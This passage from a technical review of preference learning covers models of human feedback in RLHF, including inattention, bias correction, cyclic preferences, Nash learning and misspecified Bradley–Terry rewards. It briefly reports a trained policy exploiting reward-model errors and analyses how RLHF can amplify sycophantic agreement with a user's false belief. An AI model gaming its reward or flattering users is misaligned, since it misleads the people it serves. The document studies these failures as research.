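Inattention also makes labels much less informative, even when its strength is known. Suppose a program must determine which of two responses is better, the true difference is 1 in one direction or the other, and there is no default tendency. For an error rate of at most 5%, Xing's lower bound is 4 labels at β = 1 and 325 at β = 0.1. A tenth of the attention therefore requires roughly a hundred times as many labels, and choosing questions cleverly can't avoid this if attention stays as low.

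Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Uneven attention can produce cycles in the log-odds that assigning one reward to each model can't reproduce. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The effect is small, and Xing acknowledges that it doesn't establish attention as the cause, since pooling different voters and prompts can also create cycles. Measuring how people decide could provide more direct evidence. Xing uses a separate perceptual experiment to illustrate how response times and eye movements can add information that the choices lack.

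Merker and colleagues allow attention to vary between features within a single comparison. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model,

log-odds of B over A = Σ βᵢ wᵢ (φᵢ(B) − φᵢ(A)).

If βᵢ is 0, the person answers as if feature i did not exist. Since βᵢ and wᵢ appear only as a product, a person who forgets about the laptop gives the same answers as one who doesn't care about it. The program needs other evidence to sort the features into well-taught, poorly taught and irrelevant ones. It measures how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations and queries a language model about which features are relevant to the task.

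Twelve people tested this by answering questions about a simulated arm carrying a mug. To check the learned reward, the researchers told participants what the arm should do. After ten questions, the learned reward was significantly better when the program started with the corrected belief about the weights, and also when it told people which feature to consider. Combining the two helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but people didn't significantly prefer them, and some wanted to balance all the features themselves.

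The program had the correct list of neglected features in this study, so the results don't show how well it works when it has to find them. In simulations with one neglected feature, using explanations to direct people's attention helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers contained no information about how to trade that feature off against the others.

### Giving biased answers less weight

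*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* varies β from one answer to the next. One of its examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and tend to judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A language model estimates the probability D that a person's answer reflects a bias of this kind, and the program sets

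β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02. The estimate depends on the answer the person chose, so someone who avoids the trap in the Linda problem still gets a high β.

The largest test covered 29 kinds of bias. The researchers constructed the labels themselves, favouring the biased response over the correct one three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and a language model on that reward. On new questions, the language model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. With a fixed β of 1, it answered correctly only 1.8% of the time.

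A low β can only weaken a label, since it treats the answer as random when the person may have been reliably wrong. If three labels favour the biased response and one favours the correct response, the fitted reward favours the correct response only if the biased labels' β is less than a third of the other label's β. The method therefore depends on the judge recognising the bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

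These questions had correct answers, which makes it fairly clear what counts as a bias. Many questions about preferences have no correct answer, so a judge could dismiss an unusual opinion as an error. The paper acknowledges this risk of paternalism but argues that the method reinterprets people's answers only where long-standing psychological research has found that they choose less rationally. The experiments used no human feedback, so it is unclear how often real raters would make these errors or object to the corrections.

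### People who are still learning

A person's mistakes can also become rarer with practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a formula for inferring the rewards of a Boltzmann-rational person whose own estimates of them are improving. If p(a) is the share of the time the person has chosen option a so far, the observer's estimate is

R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − average of ln p over all options),

plus a constant that doesn't affect the comparison.

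Suppose the person with the coffee cup at first thinks paths A and B are equally good, and picks each 50 times. They then realise that B is better by 1, and at β = 1 pick it 73% of the time. After 200 choices in total, the observer estimates a difference of 0.47. After 1,000, the estimate is 0.89. The early choices stay in the average, but their effect shrinks as the person makes more choices. An observer who knew when the person had learned could discard them.

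The error bound is weaker when the person rarely chooses some option, because a small error in a small probability changes its logarithm a lot. The observer must also know β, because a person whose β rises while their estimates stay the same would look much like one who is learning.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' other learner has an average loss that merely shrinks to zero. An observer can't recover how strong this learner's preferences are, because someone who always picks option A may value it far above the others or be indifferent between all the options. The observer can still act well by copying the person's latest choice in each situation. In the simplest setting, where choices don't affect later ones, the observer's total loss is at most one unit more than the person's. These results are theorems, and the paper includes no simulations or experiments with people.

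### Limiting the loss without a noise model

All of these models specify how people make mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, specify only how costly the mistakes can be. A reward r is feasible if, for every demonstrator k,

(best possible return under r) − (demonstrator k's return under r) ≤ εₖ,

where εₖ is a limit that the designer declares in advance. The mistakes can be random or systematic as long as they don't cost more than this.

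Suppose a person takes path B 73% of the time and path A 27% of the time, and the designer assumes that the person loses at most 0.3 units of reward per trip on average by not always taking the better path. If B is better by d, the average loss is 0.27d, so d can be at most about 1.1. If A is better by d, the average loss is 0.73d, so d can be at most about 0.4. The designer's assumption therefore rules out the perverse explanation, in which A is better by 1.

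A second person takes B 95% of the time, with a limit of 0.05. This allows B to be better by at most 1, or A by at most 0.05. Rewards must satisfy both people's constraints, so d must lie between −0.05 and 1. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of possible rewards. If the designer had declared too strict a limit for the first person, such as 0.2, d could be at most 0.74, which would exclude the true value of 1. A limit that is too loose would keep the true value but leave many wrong ones.

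As in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a constant reward always fits. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the feasible reward that most separates the demonstrators from a baseline that should be worse, such as random behaviour. In the cup example, this selects d = 1.

The researchers prove that the set of feasible rewards can come close to the correct set even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' mistakes together rule out enough wrong rewards. One test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that moved the agent elsewhere, and each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best return under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method that used β = 1 for everyone,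 it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method rewards what demonstrators do often, and most of them ignored most of the portals.

The second test used arithmetic problems with five tools. Each constructed demonstrator could use one tool correctly and made wrong calls to the others. With all five demonstrators, the learned model preferred the correct response to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method did so 32% of the time, worse than guessing, when averaged across the different numbers of demonstrators.

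The main practical difficulty is setting the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. But in reward learning nobody knows the true reward, so it may be hard to tell whether a tighter limit has improved the result or excluded the right answer.

### Personal, contextual and dynamic models

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that no universal formula will describe how people give feedback. It argues that human models should be personal, because people differ in personality and expertise. For example, a novice may be able to judge someone else's attempt at a task but unable to demonstrate it. Models should also be contextual, since a doctor may check an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and dynamic, because people learn, get tired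 and lose interest. The position paper poses 18 research questions and reports no experiments.

Each of the newer models captures some of the ways people depart from Boltzmann rationality. The Boltzmann policy distribution adapts to one person's habits, Xing's attention term depends on the comparison, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues let people improve with time. A combined model would be more realistic, but Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that realistic models will probably make learning harder. A model in which attention, defaults and reliability can all vary freely will fit any set of answers, whatever the reward. To benefit from the extra detail, a program would need other information, such as tasks with known rewards, repeated questions or response times.

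Evidence from people is also scarce. Laidlaw and Dragan predicted real players' actions but did not infer a reward from them. Xing used votes from real people whose true preferences nobody knew. Merker and colleagues measured how well a program recovered a reward from people's answers, but they had only 12 participants, who were following objectives the researchers had given them.

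## Preference models without a logistic curve or a single score

Most of the human models in the last section add detail to the logistic rule, but other researchers have weakened the assumptions of Bradley–Terry. The smallest change keeps a single reward without assuming a particular link function, the curve that turns a reward difference into a choice probability.

### Learning without knowing the curve

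Suppose someone picks x over y 73% of the time, y over z 73% of the time and x over z 95% of the time. Bradley–Terry can't fit all three figures, because the first two imply 88% for the third. A single reward can still fit them if x is one unit better than y, y is one unit better than z, and a different curve gives 73% for a difference of 1 and 95% for a difference of 2.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, trains language models from comparisons without choosing the curve in advance. The goal is the usual one in RLHF, to earn the highest average reward without moving more than a fixed distance from a reference model. If KL divergence measures that distance, the best policy π* gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ), where π_ref is the reference model and the distance limit determines τ. Taking logarithms gives

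r(y) − r(y′) = τ × [ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − ln(π*(y′)/π_ref(y′))].

Each candidate policy therefore implies a reward difference for every pair of responses, up to the factor τ. The program searches for the policy whose implied differences best predict people's answers through some increasing curve. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the two responses affect the answer only through one number, their reward difference.

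An unknown curve can't absorb every error in the rewards, because chains of comparisons constrain the reward differences. If the program replaced every difference d with m(d), the new differences from x to y and from y to z would still have to sum to the new difference from x to z, so m(d₁ + d₂) = m(d₁) + m(d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are multiples of d. With at least three responses to a prompt and enough variety in their differences, people's choices therefore determine the rewards up to scale and a constant. The scale doesn't matter because the distance limit fixes how strongly the policy favours high rewards.

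This argument holds only if the same curve applies to every pair. It fails if people pay more attention to some pairs than to others, as in Xing's model. Kallus also considers a weaker assumption, that the curve can vary between pairs but the better response always wins more than half the time. Choices then show only which of two responses is better, which generally isn't enough to recover the rewards up to scale unless they have a simple form, such as a linear one.

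Kallus proposes three ways to fit the policy. The first finds the best never-decreasing curve for each candidate policy. The second estimates the curve by averaging the answers to comparisons with similar implied differences. Because that average can slope either way, a reward and its negative fit equally well, so the program checks afterwards that higher rewards go with more wins. The third needs no curve. It takes comparisons two at a time and adjusts the policy to give the larger implied difference to the one in which the person chose the second response.

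One experiment simulated 1,000 comparisons per run, using curves that were increasingly unlike a logistic one. With the most extreme curve, people pick the better response 51% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.5, and 94% of the time when they differ by 2. Converting these percentages to reward differences with the logistic formula would make the second difference appear nearly 80 times as large as the first, when it is four times as large.

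All the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. As the curve became less logistic, performance fell for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. The averaging method did best throughout. The method that compares pairs of comparisons was only partly robust, because its practical version uses a logistic loss. In a test with a small Qwen3 language model and simulated preferences, the new methods were again more robust than DPO when the true curve was not logistic. Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively because there were only four runs per method.

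### Using only the direction of a preference

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) trains a policy from preferences without estimating a reward. The program makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, runs the old and new versions, and asks a person which behaviour is better. If the new version wins most of the comparisons, the program moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and otherwise it moves them the opposite way. The method assumes only that the curve relating the difference in reward to the probability of winning is smooth, increasing and symmetric, so equally good behaviours each win half the time.

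A majority vote can favor the worse policy if a policy's results vary. If a change improves nine trips in ten by 1 unit and makes the tenth worse by 20, it lowers the average reward by 1.1, but a reliable person comparing single trips would choose the new version 90% of the time. Zhang and Ying therefore let people compare batches of trajectories by their average reward. They prove that the smallest difference between policies that such votes can reliably detect shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√D, where D is the batch size. They acknowledge that people may not be able to average a large batch accurately.

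The experiments tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with one comparison of two trajectories per update. The simulated people's preferences followed either a logistic curve or a straight line. The closest competitor, ZPG, uses the same random changes but estimates the size of each improvement by assuming a logistic curve. The table gives the average return of the final policy over 50 runs.

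| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, straight line | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the logistic assumption was wrong, ZPG lost 388 points on one robot and 248 on the other, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. When the assumption was correct, ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO. The reward model did badly in both cases, so the wrong curve wasn't the main cause. Zhang and Ying say the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward.

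The drawback of Sign-SZPO is that it doesn't learn a reward function. Each answer is about one change to one version of the policy, so people have to keep answering throughout training. The bound on the number of updates also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which would be a serious obstacle for a large language model.

### Options that people like or dislike together

Both of these methods treat the error in each comparison as unrelated to the errors in others. Yet someone who likes one spy film more than average probably likes its sequel more than average too. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people pick the option with the highest reward, but draws each person's rewards from a normal distribution in which the rewards for different options can be correlated. This relaxes the independence of irrelevant alternatives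 and allows for near-duplicates such as the red and blue buses.

Pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations. For example, they can't show that only x and y are correlated when x, y and z have the same average reward and spread.

| Correlation between x and y | Any option chosen over any other | z chosen from all three |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 50% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 43% |

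When the rewards of x and y rise and fall together, z has to exceed only about one value to be the best of the three. When they move in opposite directions, one of them is usually high, so z is best less often. The pairwise choices are the same in every row. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit the same pairwise choices, whatever the average rewards are. Asking people to choose the best of three options determines both the averages and the correlations, up to scale and a constant.

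The extra detail requires more data because each pair of options has its own correlation. A hundred options have 4,950 pairs, and the number of three-way rankings the researchers' method requires grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

In simulations where options were equally popular but strongly correlated, the best-of-three model used a person's ranking of four options to correctly predict their choice between two others 79% of the time. The logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to larger choice sets, did no better than chance.

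Gains were much smaller on real data. The researchers ran the same test on 16 versions of datasets about jokes, films and sushi. To the nearest percentage point, the best-of-three model's median accuracy matched the logit model's in 14 cases, was two points higher in one and one point lower in the other. A correlated model trained only on pairs did worse than the logit model in all 16.

Correlations may matter more when a program chooses several options to offer. For a two-item sushi menu, the logit model selected fatty tuna and tuna, which tend to appeal to the same people. The best-of-three model selected tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion, and more people found their favourite on that menu.

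### Majorities that go in a circle

The normal model cannot represent a cycle, whatever its averages and correlations, because in any pair the option with the higher average wins more than half of the comparisons. But a group can produce a cycle even if each member is consistent. Suppose three people rank three responses from best to worst as follows.

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | y₁, y₂, y₃ |
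| 2 | y₂, y₃, y₁ |
| 3 | y₃, y₁, y₂ |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, persons 1 and 2 prefer y₂ to y₃, and persons 2 and 3 prefer y₃ to y₁, each a two-thirds majority. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no single reward can match all three. Changing the link function or using a larger neural network can't help, as long as each response gets one number.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without ties, a reward can match the majority on every pair of responses exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. It also proves that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. This second result assumes at least three people who draw their rankings independently from a distribution in which no response is overwhelmingly better than another.

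The problem may be less serious than this theorem suggests. A single cycle among thousands of responses satisfies it, even if a reward fits nearly every other pair. With only three responses, Liu and colleagues found cycles in about 6% of randomly chosen mixtures of the six possible rankings. Xing analysed Chatbot Arena votes and found that cycles played only a small part in them.

### Scoring pairs instead of responses

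The general preference model can represent cycles by giving each response a list of numbers, v(y), and scoring pairs of responses:

s(y, y′) = v(y)ᵀ W v(y′), with P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(y, y′))).

The matrix W is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. Swapping the two responses therefore reverses the sign of the score, and the two choice probabilities add up to one.

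With two numbers per response, v(y) is a vector in the plane, and the score is proportional to the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second. Three vectors of equal length spaced 120° apart reproduce the cycle. With the scale set to 0.8, each step in the cycle has a score of 0.8 × sin 120°, or about ln 2, which gives a choice probability of two-thirds. Bradley–Terry is the special case where v(y) = (r(y), 1) and W is chosen so that s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′).

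Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that the model can fail to represent a response that is better than everything in a cycle. On the flat surface, a response beats those whose arrows lie within a half-turn anticlockwise of its own. The arrows of three responses in a cycle spread around the whole circle, so no half-turn contains them all and no fourth response can beat all three. Longer lists of numbers solve this case, but the researchers prove that for any fixed length, a more complicated cycle causes the same problem.

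They therefore add an ordinary reward:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′).

The idea comes from a theorem that splits any such score into a transitive part, which ranks the responses, and a cyclic part, which averages to zero for each response. Suppose y₄ beats each of the three responses in the cycle with log-odds of 2. The average score against all four responses, counting a response against itself as zero, is 1.5 for y₄ and −0.5 for each of the others. Using these averages as rewards accounts for all of y₄'s wins and leaves only the original cycle.

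The trained model doesn't fully separate the parts. The cyclic part averages to zero only if the lists v(y) do, and in one trained model their average was about (0.13, −0.51). The product of v(y), W and this average depends only on y, so it acts as a second reward that r(y) doesn't include. A developer who read r(y) as the overall quality of a response would miss this part of the ranking.

Huang and colleagues trained each kind of model on the same dataset of about 80,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four responses. The table shows the average scores, using the better of two sizes for the general and hybrid models.

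| Base language model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The hybrid gained 1.7 points over Bradley–Terry with the smaller model and 0.85 with the larger one. These gains are hard to interpret because choosing the better size after seeing the scores favours the new models, and removing one component of the hybrid changed its score by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. Most of the benchmark also tests whether a model can identify the best response, so it provides little evidence about cyclic preferences.

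### A policy that no other beats

If the preferences contain a cycle, there may be no best response to train a language model towards. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, looks for the best policy instead. If P(π over π′) is the chance that people prefer a random response from π to one from π′, the method solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′).

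The solution wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. For the three-person cycle, it gives each response with probability 1/3. Against y₁, it wins 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the time, and the same is true against the other two. A Bradley–Terry fit to equally frequent comparisons gives all three responses the same reward, so the trained model would keep the mix of responses it started with.

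The probabilities in the solution don't measure how much people like each response. If y₁'s majority over y₂ grew from 67% to 90%, y₁'s probability would fall to 23% and y₃'s would rise to 55%. y₃ would gain because its strongest opponent, y₂, would lose to y₁ by a larger majority.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash solution always gives the same response exactly when a majority prefers that response to each of the others. Under their assumptions, such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, so they argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences. But when there is a winner, the method can ignore large minorities. In one of their examples, 53%, 52% and 51% of people prefer y₄ to three other responses, respectively. The solution always gives y₄, although 49% prefer one of the others to it. Their analysis leaves out the usual penalty for departing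 from the reference model, which would keep some variety under either method.

Huang and colleagues tested a related kind of training, in which a language model repeatedly generates responses and learns to favour those that the preference model predicts will beat the rest. They began with extra weight on the transitive part of the hybrid and gradually added the cyclic part. With preference models based on the small Gemma model, the language model trained with the hybrid won 46.8% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the general preference model. The hybrid's result also reflects the gradual schedule, which the other two didn't use, and the judges were GPT models instead of people.

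### What a false Bradley–Terry model recovers

Developers who fit Bradley–Terry to preferences that violate it still get a reward. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that, apart from a constant, the usual loss is proportional to the average over compared pairs of

KL(true choice probability ‖ predicted choice probability).

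With unlimited data, fitting gives the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's real choices, with more weight on pairs that people compare more often.

In the three-person cycle, whoever selects the comparisons can therefore decide the ranking. If nobody compares y₃ with y₁, the fit ranks y₁ first, y₂ second and y₃ last, each scoring ln 2 higher than the next. It then predicts that people will choose y₁ over y₃ 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. If the missing comparison is y₁ with y₂ instead, the fit ranks y₂ first.

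Pukdee and colleagues also show that Bradley–Terry is exactly right when the preferred responses to a prompt come from one source and the rejected responses come independently from another. A response's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second, so a response three times as common in the first source gets a reward of ln 3. If a developer instead creates each preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and the model may be wrong. Even when the model is right, the reward measures which source a response resembles, including in its quirks of style.

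The closest model can also reverse a preference that seems clear in the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) constructs an example with four responses to a user who holds a false belief. The second column gives each response's type, and the third shows how often the original language model produces it, which determines how often people compare it with the others.

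| Response | Type | Share | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Agrees with the user | 10% | −0.274 |
| b | Agrees with the user | 50% | 0.024 |
| c | Corrects the user | 30% | 0.145 |
| d | Corrects the user | 10% | −0.281 |

People choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% and c over b 64%, which is a cycle. They choose a over b 49% of the time, over c 41% and over d 13%. Shapira and colleagues measure bias towards agreement as the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response, across all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response. The result is 0.316, so by this measure people favour agreement, but the average fitted reward is 0.066 lower for agreeing responses than for correcting ones.

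The two measures differ mainly because b almost always beats d. That win has log-odds of 3.9, which dominates the average, but only about a fifth of the comparisons between the two types are between b and d. The most common comparison is between b and c, which c usually wins. Overall, agreeing responses win only 48% of the votes. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their vote counts, as in the Borda result, so the fitted reward isn't unreasonable here. Swapping the labels "agrees" and "corrects" would give a case where the log-odds favour correction and the reward favours agreement.

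Shapira and colleagues also prove that a large enough bias does carry over to the reward. If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are wrong by ε on average, the gap in reward is at least

bias − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

If the probabilities are between 20% and 80% and the average error is 2 percentage points, any bias above 0.125, equivalent to a win rate of about 53%, must carry over. The bound guarantees nothing in the four-response example, because the errors are large and one probability is 98%.

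### The case for keeping Bradley–Terry

A model with one number per response has much less to learn than one with a separate probability for every pair. Ten responses have nine independent reward differences but 45 pairs. If Bradley–Terry is roughly right, we can repeat nine well-chosen comparisons enough times to predict the other 36. The general preference model also shares information between pairs, but it has to learn several numbers per response.

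The wrong curve also distorts rankings less than probabilities. Suppose people's choices follow some other increasing curve, all pairs are equally common and the reward is unrestricted. A response with a higher true reward then wins more votes, so Bradley–Terry still ranks it higher. In the example with x, y and z, the fit predicts 77%, 77% and 91% instead of 73%, 73% and 95%, but keeps the right order. The sizes of the reward differences can still be wrong, which matters when a robot must weigh a small, certain gain against a large, unlikely loss.

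Pukdee and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on simulated choices that either followed the Bradley–Terry formula or were altered to violate it. The alteration left the target, the closest Bradley–Terry model, unchanged. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were about equally close to the target in both cases, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.6 percentage points when the choices violated the formula and 2.8 when they followed it. The experiment doesn't show that the ranking is always preserved, because cycles and uneven sampling can change the target itself.

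A single reward is also convenient to optimise. A program can score a thousand responses separately and pick the highest, or pass the scores to any standard reinforcement learning method. A model that only compares pairs may not rank any one response above all the others.

The choice of training comparisons may matter more than the choice between these models. Pukdee and colleagues fitted the same kind of Bradley–Terry reward, linear in a frozen embedding, to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. On a common test set labelled by another reward model, accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 82.2%. The best result came from the dataset that also supplied the test questions, but accuracy still varied by over four points among the other three. That difference is larger than the hybrid's gain over Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, although the two tests aren't directly comparable.
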